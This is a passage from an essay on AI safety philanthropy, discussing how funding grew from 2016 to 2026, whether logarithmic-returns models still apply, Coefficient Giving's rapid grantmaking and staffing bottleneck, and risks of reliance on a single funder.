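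The size of the increase doesn't show whether funders used the model. Listed AI safety funding grew from $6.56 million in 2016 to about $570 million in 2025, roughly 87 times as much. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, the next dollar in 2025 was only about 1/87 as valuable as in 2016. Funders may have ignored the model, or the field may have been so short of money that another dollar was still an excellent buy in 2025, as the earlier illustration with AI safety suggests. Richer donors, better AI and earlier expected dates for advanced AI would all be expected to raise budgets without FHI's influence, and funders mention these reasons constantly.

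### The money from AI companies

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes so much staff time. Six months later, that spending was on course to nearly triple. In August the funder committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest grant, $160 million for an alignment research organisation called Resolution, is about 24 times what the whole field spent in 2016.

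Much more money may come from people who became rich by building AI, such as Anthropic's employees. But staff usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell their shares, and new foundations need time to hire people to choose grants. Donors who want to spend quickly argue that work over the next two years therefore depends on money already available. Organisations founded now could be ready for larger grants when the new money arrives.

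Coefficient Giving is acting on much the same view. It has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. It expects most of its grants to be worth making even if AI takes longer to arrive, which makes moving quickly less risky.

The funder mentions a shortage of its own staff more often than any other shortage. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it expected to give about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026. It closed a call for applications to free up time to recruit founders for projects that nobody had proposed. It also competes for staff with AI companies, where some of the people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year. The success of these companies creates new donors, but it also makes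 it harder to hire people to advise those donors.

The models have trouble when a field has more money than it can spend well, because they measure the resources going to a problem as a single quantity. If a field has $5 billion and only enough grantmakers to spend $2 billion well, another dollar adds almost nothing, while another good grantmaker may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Cotton-Barratt's formulas work for labour as well as money, but they don't show what happens when one is plentiful and the other is scarce.

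More donors could also make the field less dependent on one funder. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. If one foundation supplies most of the money, a project it misjudges may never start, and researchers have reason to propose what they think it wants. New donors would help only if they judged projects for themselves. Someone who has just left an AI company rich but is new to philanthropy may well ask the same few advisers as everyone else.
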